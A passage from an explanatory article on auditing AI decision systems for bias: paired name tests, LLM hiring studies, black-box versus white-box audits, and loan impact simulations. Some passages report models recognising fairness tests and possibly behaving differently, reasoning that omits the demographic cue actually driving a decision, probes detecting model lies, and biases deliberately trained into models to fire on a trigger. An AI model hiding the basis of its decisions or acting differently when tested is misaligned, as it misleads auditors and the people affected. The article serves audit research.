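4. Submit some versions twice unchanged, and some with two names from the same group, to see how often the outcome changes anyway.
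5. Count the pairs whose outcomes differ, separately for each direction.

A version with no name is another useful control, because a gap between two groups does not show whether one gains or the other loses. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included such a version and found that adding any name lowered a résumé's score with some models and raised it with others.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés to a screening program twice, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name.

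| | Version B passes | Version B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Version A fails | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The pass rates are 44% and 42%, so the impact ratio is 0.42/0.44, or about 0.95, and the program easily passes the four-fifths rule. To find out whether it responds to the name, the auditor needs only the 60 discordant pairs, in which one version passed and the other failed. If the name made no systematic difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 30 and 30. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from that:

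χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 6.67

b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs. A value this high would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Some researchers use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 6.02 and a probability of 1.4%. Both results are evidence that the program responds to the attribute, even though it passes the four-fifths rule.

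Pairing makes the gap detectable because most of the variation between résumés comes from qualifications, which are identical within each pair and so cancel out. If the auditor had treated the two versions as samples of 1,000 different people, the z statistic would have been only 0.90, far from significant.

Outcomes can differ within pairs even when the overall result is zero. With 30 discordant pairs in each direction, neither group would lose overall, but 60 applications would have had a different outcome under a different name. The cause could be randomness in the program or a reaction to particular names that has nothing to do with race. The repeated and same-group submissions in step 4 help distinguish these causes.

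### Tests of earlier models

Many of the best-known studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, those results did not agree with each other.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public-records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones.

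With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap cannot tell whether the model detected race and sex but ignored them, or failed to detect them.

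Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite for race. They tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They added 120 names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and checked which names appeared on the closest matches. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages do not measure the size of the advantage.

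Results differed on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they got the job, and found that the models tended to favour White applicants. Gaebler and colleagues list *What's in a Name?* (2024) among the studies whose results went in the opposite direction to theirs.

An auditor can also change the dialect instead of the name. "He be working late" in African American English means roughly the same as "He usually works late", but it can signal the speaker's race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when a prompt mentioned race, but with words such as "lazy" when only the dialect suggested it. Models also proposed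 less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. A test that used only prompts mentioning race would have missed this, and might even have suggested a bias in favour of Black people.

The models in that study are old, but part of the cause may persist in newer ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which developers use to score answers during post-training, are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and tend to score mainstream English higher. An auditor who changes the dialect should also include a version in informal mainstream English, since a model may be responding to informality rather than dialect.

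### Newer models and more realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether adding realistic hiring details to a prompt affects bias. They gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash résumés that differed in signals of race or sex, along with an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

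The additions to the prompt interacted in ways that were hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's company description, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

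Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal and found no mention of race or sex in the model's reasoning.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest comparison of models. They matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real job postings, creating 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White, and asked 14 models whether to call each applicant. A similar test compared men with women. The table shows the gaps for eight of the models in percentage points. An asterisk marks gaps that were not statistically significant.

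| Model | Released | White rate − Black rate | Only White version passed | Only Black version passed | Male rate − female rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
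| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | 871 | 904 | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

Only the oldest model favoured White and male applicants. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black applicants, and four showed no significant racial gap. Most gaps were small enough to pass the four-fifths rule easily. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, yet its decision differed between the two versions in nearly 12% of pairs. Gao and colleagues did not report same-group pairs, so it is unclear how many of these changes were due to race.

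Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less bias in more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, changing only the name, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the pass rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

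The researchers also planted artificial gaps of known size in some rankings to see whether their method would detect them. The method reliably detected the larger gaps but not the smallest. Every auditor who reports no bias ought to run this kind of check. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each field, so it covers a narrow range of applicants.

A third recent study found an advantage for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate each applicant's salary, acting as either a recruiter or a senior personnel expert. All ten combinations of model and role gave men a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899. Differences by race were less consistent. Some of the models tested were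 older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

### Why the results disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed an older bias and that later models moved towards neutrality. Their results fit this account, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

The age of the model cannot be the whole explanation, because studies of the same model also disagree. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues asked it to rate teachers, but men and White people when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to call about entry-level jobs. The two teams may have used different releases of the model. They also used different applications, names and instructions, any of which could have affected the results.

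The measured bias also depends on which output is tested. GPT-4o-mini was more likely to call women for interviews in one study but estimated higher salaries for men in another. These results are compatible, since a model could favour women for interviews while reproducing the pay gap in its training data.

Other parts of the prompt can shift the result in either direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research in which job advertisements for male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. The other studies it summarises mostly point towards a preference for women, so the wording of an advertisement might partly explain the exceptions.

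Some apparent disagreements may come from the tests themselves. Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favoured minorities when rating people one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and did not find it. They did find that candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, which was as large as any demographic difference they measured on the same outcome. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

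The researchers also nearly misread one of their own results. In one part of the experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that subset had appeared on weaker applications than the White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

Chance can also produce differences in scores, especially when researchers look at many combinations of model and job. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) made 80 versions of each résumé with Indian names and found no overall difference in scores. Some examples suggested differences for particular models and jobs, but some of these may be due to chance.

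### What a name signals

A name can suggest class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts with the White names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, an average of 92% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% for the Black names. An employer might therefore be reacting to a guess about family background.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were responding to the social class a name suggests by comparing names within each group. If employers cared about class, Black women with names typical of better-educated families should have received more callbacks than other Black women. The correlation between callbacks and mothers' education was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, although none was statistically significant. Kline and colleagues sent far more applications and could not detect any difference between first names within the same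 race and sex.

These tests weaken the class explanation but do not eliminate it. An employer who assumed that everyone with a Black-sounding name came from a poor family would treat all such names alike, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the assumption. But the employer would be using race to guess at class, and the applicant would still lose the interview. Kline and colleagues expect courts to be just as sceptical of an employer who says a name was only a guide to productivity.

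Age is easier to control. Names go in and out of fashion, and both field experiments chose names common among people born in the late 1970s. Those people are now around fifty, so an auditor who puts their names on the résumés of recent graduates may create a mismatch between name and age. Stating the same age in both versions helps, as does choosing names common in that age group. Some signals are harder to separate, and *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that make decisions, warns that Hispanic-sounding names do not isolate race.

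How common a name is in the training text may also affect a language model's output. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones, roughly matching the relative sizes of the two populations. Changing how they matched the frequencies could reverse which race had the advantage in most tests. Names with realistic frequencies are better for estimating what happens to actual applicants, while equally common names are better for isolating the effect of race. An auditor should report both results, because a company could otherwise choose the more favourable one.

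### Whether race can change "alone"

A deeper objection is that it may not make sense to change a person's race and nothing else. Race affects where people grow up, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so a Black applicant who had been White all along would probably have a different résumé. Two identical résumés might also represent different achievements if one applicant had to overcome discrimination to earn the same qualifications.

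The best reply is that a paired test changes a signal the decision-maker receives, not anyone's race, and that this change is well defined. Bertrand and Mullainathan accept this limit and note that their results strictly concern how a name sounds. This is a defense of the experiment, but it narrows the conclusion. A program can treat two identical résumés the same way and still be unfair to people who faced greater obstacles in building one.

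The auditor must also decide which signals to change. Bertrand and Mullainathan used only names because they thought membership of a minority organisation would convey more than race. Keita and colleagues changed several signals together because real résumés contain many clues. Their male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A recruiter might reasonably treat such words as information about the applicant.

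They therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. Changing several signals at once may be closer to real life, but the auditor has to test them separately to find out which ones the model responded to.

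Even a bundle may not signal every group equally well. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' race or ethnicity. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but in only 8% for White versions, usually because they said they couldn't tell. Comparisons with the White version were therefore closer to comparing a stated race with no stated race.

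### Whether test prompts predict behaviour in use

Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that a simple prompt can give false reassurance. The same models with the same anti-bias instructions passed the test with a simple prompt and failed the one with a more realistic prompt. Most of their prompts still lacked a detailed job description. Adding realism does not always increase bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps when they disguised the comparison by mixing candidates of different quality.

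Models may also behave differently when a prompt is obviously a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all the candidates equal in every case. The models gave tied ranks to identical candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood too, so the ties are not clear evidence that they were trying to appear fair. With the disguised comparisons, models volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time, so disguise at least makes it less likely that they will behave differently because they recognise a test.

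The decision must also resemble one that people make in practice. *AgentFairBench* asked models to decide, yes or no, whether to escalate emergency patients. A clinician who reviewed the cases objected that triage sets the order in which patients are seen and does not turn them away. *AgentFairBench* therefore gives its triage results less weight than its hiring and lending results.

The surest remedy is to test the employer's own system with its real instructions, job descriptions and a sample of past applications. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the company changes the model or the prompt. Even then, the test covers only the model's output, and recruiters' ability to overrule it is a weak safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using racially biased recommendations from a simulated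 AI. Even when the bias was only moderate, they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Disadvantage that comes through proxies

A paired test cannot detect a disadvantage that comes from something both versions share. For example, if a screening program ignores names and sex but usually rejects anyone with a career break, and such breaks are much more common among women, changing only the name on an application will not reveal the disadvantage to women.

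| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a career break | 5% | 40% |
| Pass rate without a break | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate with a break | 10% | 10% |
| Overall pass rate | 57.5% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 0.70. But changing "Emily" to "Greg" on a résumé with a career break leaves the break in place, so the program gives the same answer. The auditor will find no discordant pairs, however many résumés they submit.

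The same limit applies when an employer removes names before screening. When Gaebler and colleagues removed them from their teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between real groups of applicants changed little. The models could still infer race and sex from what remained. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence that nine other models could infer demographic information from the prose of résumés that had no identifying details. An auditor therefore needs to compare group selection rates as well as run paired tests.

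An auditor who suspects a particular proxy can run a second paired test that changes the proxy instead. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. Some versions listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. With realistic prompts, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

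A college can signal prestige or region as well as race. To check whether race explained the gap, the researchers used white-box access to find patterns inside the models that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of prompts. They then neutralised those patterns. The gap shrank, which suggests that the models were using the college as a clue to race.

To test the program that rejects people with career breaks, the auditor could submit each résumé with and without the break. This would show how large the penalty is but not whether it is justified, which depends on how well people who have taken breaks perform in the job.

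## What testing from outside cannot show

Paired tests and comparisons of selection rates treat the system as a black box. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. In mathbabe's blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor replies point by point, arguing that an auditor's job is to decide whether a system harms people and that the right evidence is how it treats real people.

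The arguments against relying on black-box tests are that outputs do not reveal causes, that sampling misses rare failures, that the tested version may not be the one in use, and that an auditor finds only what the test covers. Casper and colleagues make all of these arguments except the one about versions. An auditor could accept some and reject others.

### Causes

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women. The model may have learned from unfair labels, it may penalise career breaks, or a separate filter may reject applications before they reach the model. Each fault needs a different repair, but all three could produce the same selection rates. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor who can see only inputs and outputs cannot study such a filter separately from the model. The main repair that black-box results allow is to train the model on the cases it got wrong,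 which can leave the underlying fault in place.

Mathbabe replies that finding the fault is somebody else's job, because an auditor who was also paid to fix systems would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. The study of the American health program gives some support to both sides. The researchers found the bias by comparing the program's scores with patients' health, but to explain it they had to know that the program predicted cost. Much of US law also takes a developer's intentions into account, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defends black-box access as the minimum, accepts that outputs cannot reveal them.

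A harder question is whether a bias inside a model matters if it doesn't appear in the outputs. The post on mathbabe says no, provided that the system consistently passes a range of tests for discrimination. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, give a reason to doubt that a few tests can establish this. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model texts that suggest, for example, one race or another, and find the direction in its internal activity that tracks the difference. This direction is the steering vector, v.
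2. Remove explicit mentions of race from a test case and cancel any remaining signal along v, which leaves the neutral activity h₀.
3. Replace the activity with h₀ + λv, moving λ in steps from −1 (White) to +1 (Black), and record the model's decision each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the decisions. Its slope is the sensitivity score.

In a credit-scoring task, changing the applicant's stated sex altered Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of bad credit by less than one percentage point, but the sensitivity score was about 5. In another task, models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single quoted remark. The table compares two black-box tests with two versions of the steering test. Positive figures mean more convictions for Black defendants.

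| Model | Dialect of the remark changed | Race stated | Steering vector from dialect texts | Steering vector from texts about racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul 7B (a legal model) | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The black-box figures are gaps in conviction rates and the steering figures are slopes, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering tests always agree on the direction of the bias, while the black-box results depend heavily on how the auditor signals race. But when the auditor stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often, the opposite of what the steering tests suggest. A sensitivity score therefore does not predict how a model will decide a particular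 case.

A high sensitivity score can still be a sign that the black-box test was too narrow. When the researchers used inputs with stronger indirect clues to gender, the gaps in the black-box results grew towards those found by steering. A high score is a good reason to write more tests, but it is not enough to establish discrimination.

### Rare failures and later versions

An auditor cannot try every possible input. Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is free of a fault. With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures directly by calculating which small changes to an input would push the output in a chosen direction. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody can yet analyse a large network thoroughly enough to rule failures out.

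The auditor on mathbabe objects that real audits use all the available historical data rather than invented inputs. This answers the complaint that test cases are artificial well, but historical data cover only people who have already applied. If a hiring tool misreads certificates from one country and only two people with such certificates have applied, the records contain almost no evidence about how it will treat the next hundred. The fault could affect nearly every applicant from that country while barely changing the overall selection rate.

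The system may also change after the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies mathematically how to audit the demographic parity gap of a model that its owner may later update. White-box access alone does not solve the problem, because an auditor who inspected the weights in March still has to find out whether the company is using them in June. Black-box tests have an advantage here because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, an auditor can reuse a test after the developer redesigns the model, as long as the form of the inputs and outputs stays the same. An auditor should also record the date of each test and the version of the system tested.

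### Biases nobody thought to test

An auditor who changes only names in test inputs will not discover that a model penalises informal writing. Access to the development process can suggest what else to test. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that if the people who rated a model's training answers came from a narrow group, the auditor can look for that group's biases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated part of the search using only black-box access:

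1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes features that might influence the outcome.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the feature changed decisions more often in one direction.
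4. The researchers keep only features that the model seldom gave as a reason for its decision.

Tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions found preferences for women and minorities that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and others that nobody had specified. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often when the applicant appeared proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often when the application was formal in tone. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description did not mention languages. Whether such a preference is unfair depends on the job or loan, so the auditor still has to make that judgement.

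The search still misses any bias that the language model doesn't propose. The method also discards biases that the tested model's output openly mentions, so an empty result doesn't show that the model is unbiased. It reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, mainly because that model's reasoning often mentioned applicants' demographics.

### Whether outputs are enough to measure a gap

Outputs may be enough for the narrower task of measuring discrimination. Disparate impact is defined by a system's decisions, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between the average decisions for two groups. An auditor with enough representative decisions can therefore estimate the gap without knowing how the system works.

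Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much further access would help. They trained 1,650 very small classifiers, each on its own synthetic data. Each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction from five inputs, including the person's group. To make the gap between groups vary widely, they penalised it when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others.

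The auditor in this experiment was a neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured, then used it to estimate the gaps of 253 others. They varied the number of queries behind each estimate, the size of the probe, and its access to the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, and then the activity in the classifier's internal layers.

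| What the auditor had more of | Range tested | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 100 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02–0.10 |
| Access to the classifier | Predictions only to all internal layers | 0.01–0.03 |

An error of 0.10 means the estimate was ten percentage points from the true gap. More queries helped much more than deeper access, probably because the outputs already contain the information and the main difficulty is estimating two averages from a small sample.

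Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found more mixed results when an auditor gathers evidence one query at a time. Richer outputs greatly reduced the number of queries needed for some fairness measures, but helped little when the system was close to the threshold between passing and failing, which is when an auditor most needs help.

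The experiment by Goyal and colleagues is good evidence for the narrow claim about measuring a gap, but its figures may not carry over to large models. It used classifiers with five inputs, which are easy to sample, whereas a language model accepts almost any text and its bias can change with how realistic the prompt is. The probe also learned from more than a thousand similar models with known gaps, and no auditor has such a collection for commercial language models. "More access" meant seeing internal activity for the same queries, so the experiment did not test other uses of white-box access, such as searching for failures or training the model further. It also did not test whether the auditor could find a cause or an unsuspected bias.

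How much access helps also depends on what the auditor is asking. In another experiment, the team trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the AUC averaged 0.99 for the type of lie the probes were trained on but only 0.67 for new types, so even an auditor who can see inside a model may learn to recognise only familiar problems. Checking whether a provider's answers were genuine did require deeper access. This weakens the assurance in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also co-written by Cen, that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice.

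### Testing auditors on planted biases

When an auditor finds no bias in an ordinary model, nobody can be sure whether the model is fair or the auditor missed something. If researchers have deliberately trained a bias into the model, they know it is there and can tell when an auditor misses it. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same idea when they planted gaps in their rankings, but a bias planted in the model tests more of the auditor's work, including the choice of what to look for.

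Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three biases in copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical exam questions. Some copies were biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, some towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and some towards low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, the researchers used 1,500 training questions that mentioned the relevant characteristic and 500 that did not, so that the model would show the bias only when the characteristic was present.

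Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, then acted as the auditor. It was told that the model under test answered medical questions and might be biased, but not which bias to look for. It started with ten of the model's answers, three of them to questions of the kind that triggered the bias. It could then write its own cases and question the model for up to 15 turns. A separate language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 against a description of the planted bias.

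| Planted bias | Models audited | How often the model's reasoning used the bias openly | Average turns the auditor used, with black-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Gender | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

The auditor was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. The more often a model's written reasoning used its bias, the better the auditor did, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box auditing therefore worked best when the written reasoning revealed the bias, which a biased model's reasoning may not do. The auditor also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns.

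The researchers then gave the auditor tools for looking inside the models. All three tools they tried helped with the race bias. One showed words related to the model's internal activity, and for one model these included "Asians" and "minimal", which helped the auditor identify underdosing. But a tool meant to push models towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points. In one case it made the model invent a prescription for lithium, and the auditor wasted time on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age.

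All 163 models had a planted bias, so the experiment shows how well the auditor found biases but not how often it would report bias in an unbiased model. A fuller test would include unbiased models without telling the auditor which they were.

Planted biases may also be easier to find than natural ones, partly because they can be larger. An age-biased model that Wang and colleagues examined chose the planted answer in about 72% of the cases meant to trigger it, whereas the largest effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in ordinary models was 6 percentage points. An auditor might notice a strong bias in three sample answers but would need far more to notice a weak one. Each planted bias also follows one simple rule, while a natural bias may be spread across many tasks and mixed with real medical differences between groups.

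Training a bias into a model can damage it in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that, in an earlier collection of models with planted decision rules, conversational quality fell to 85.7% of the original model's score and the naturalness of the models' reasoning to 46.7%. This damage could give the auditor extra clues or destroy useful ones. To limit the damage in the medical models, the researchers tried blending the trained weights with the original ones, which kept more of the original abilities. This makes the test more realistic, but the exam questions are still simpler than decisions about real patients.

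### Harms that users notice

An auditor who finds every planted bias may still be looking for the wrong harms. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a way to audit language models with fewer queries, cautions that fairness measures are only proxies for real-world harm. A participatory audit addresses this by asking people who use a system, or are affected by it, to set the standards and judge whether the system meets them.

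*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three such workshops, held with 21 people at a Scottish university. Before using the test system, participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They then searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to judge meaning. After each task, they marked their concerns on the results and on a diagram of how the search system worked.

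For the query "famous doctor", the neural program scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of whether the most relevant results come first, while the keyword program scored 0.09. A specialist who looked only at that measure would have found no fault with the neural program. The participants noticed that most of the doctors were men, and asked how the system defined fame and where the articles came from. They also wanted to be able to report harmful results and correct the ranking. When the researchers added filters and a button to balance the results, one participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Balancing the results cannot add people who are missing from the collection.

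Rezk and colleagues sorted the concerns into four kinds: effects on what people know and believe, on who is visible, on whether users can inspect and challenge the system, and on society more widely. Specialists can measure some of these effects. For example, they could compare the share of women among doctors in the results with the share in the whole collection.

In the last task, the researchers had moved an irrelevant biography into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants accepted the list as genuine and questioned the biography only after the organisers had repeatedly prompted them to look more closely. Their good experience with the neural program had made them less critical of it. Users can suggest harms to investigate, but an auditor should not take their silence as evidence that a system is sound.

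The workshops were small and drew participants from one campus, most of them under 35, so they may have missed problems that matter to older people or to those who seldom use search engines. Participants also linked biased rankings to misinformation and political polarisation. Those effects would arise after people had read and acted on the results, so neither users nor researchers could measure them by examining the rankings.

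## Simulating the effects of a system on people

Suppose a bank refuses loans to two people with the same income and credit score. One borrows from a parent, while the other takes out an expensive short-term loan, falls behind on the payments and has a lower credit score a year later. The bank made the same decision twice, so a paired test or a comparison of approval rates would not reveal a problem. But if one group has less family wealth to fall back on, equal decisions will tend to hurt that group more.

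The same can happen in medicine. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that allocates treatment equally at diagnosis, but patients with poor access to follow-up care may still end up in worse health.

An impact simulation estimates such consequences. (Some auditors also call it a simulation when they send a system invented job applications, but that tests the system's outputs rather than what happens to people afterwards.)

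### Building a simulation

A basic simulation has six parts.

1. **A starting population.** The auditor creates simulated people with the characteristics that matter, such as group, income and credit score, preferably drawn from real data.
2. **A decision rule.** This is the system under audit or a simplified copy of it, such as "approve everyone with a score above 650".
3. **A response rule.** This states how each decision changes a person's circumstances, for example how many points a borrower's credit score falls after a default.
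4. **Repeated rounds.** The changed population applies again. If the operator would retrain the system on the new records, the auditor retrains it too.
5. **A comparison without the system.** The auditor runs the same population under the previous rule, or with no decisions at all.
6. **A range of assumptions.** The auditor repeats everything with different response rules to see whether the conclusion changes.

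Without the comparison in step 5, an auditor could blame the system for a trend that would have happened anyway. If the gap between two groups' average scores grows from 60 points to 70 with the system, but would have grown to 75 under the old rule, the system has slowed the gap's growth.

The response rule is usually the hardest part to get right. The operator has records of its applicants and can run its own system on them, but it often doesn't know what happened to the people it turned away.

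### A lending example

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built one of the first such models. In their main example, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if p is above two-thirds. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it gains only if p is above 0.8.

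| Chance of repayment | Expected change in the borrower's score | Lender's expected profit, if a repaid loan earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

This lender will not lend to people with a 75% chance of repaying, even though a loan would benefit them on average. Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that the loss from a default, relative to the gain from repayment, is larger for the lender than for borrowers. Such a lender may still lend less than would be best for the group.

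Now suppose a regulator requires equal approval rates. Of Group B's 900 applicants, 540 (60%) have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. Of Group A's 100 applicants, only 20 have a 90% chance. The most profitable way to comply is to keep approving 60% of Group B and approve 40 more people from Group A. The effect on Group A depends on who those 40 people are.

| | Extra borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying | Extra borrowers have a 50% chance of repaying |
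|---|---|---|
| Total change for the first 20 borrowers | +1,050 | +1,050 |
| Total change for the 40 extra borrowers | +750 | −1,500 |
| Average change across all 100 applicants | +18 | −4.5 |
| Average change without the requirement | +10.5 | +10.5 |

The same requirement helps Group A in one case and harms it in the other, although the approval rates are identical. An auditor who checked only for demographic parity would find no problem with either lender.

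Group size also matters. In the second case, if Group A were as large as Group B, approving 40% of Group A's applicants would mean accepting too many risky borrowers. The lender would make more money by cutting Group B's approval rate to 20%, which would protect Group A's scores but deny loans to hundreds of people in Group B who would probably have repaid them. Liu and colleagues accordingly find that over-lending is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small.

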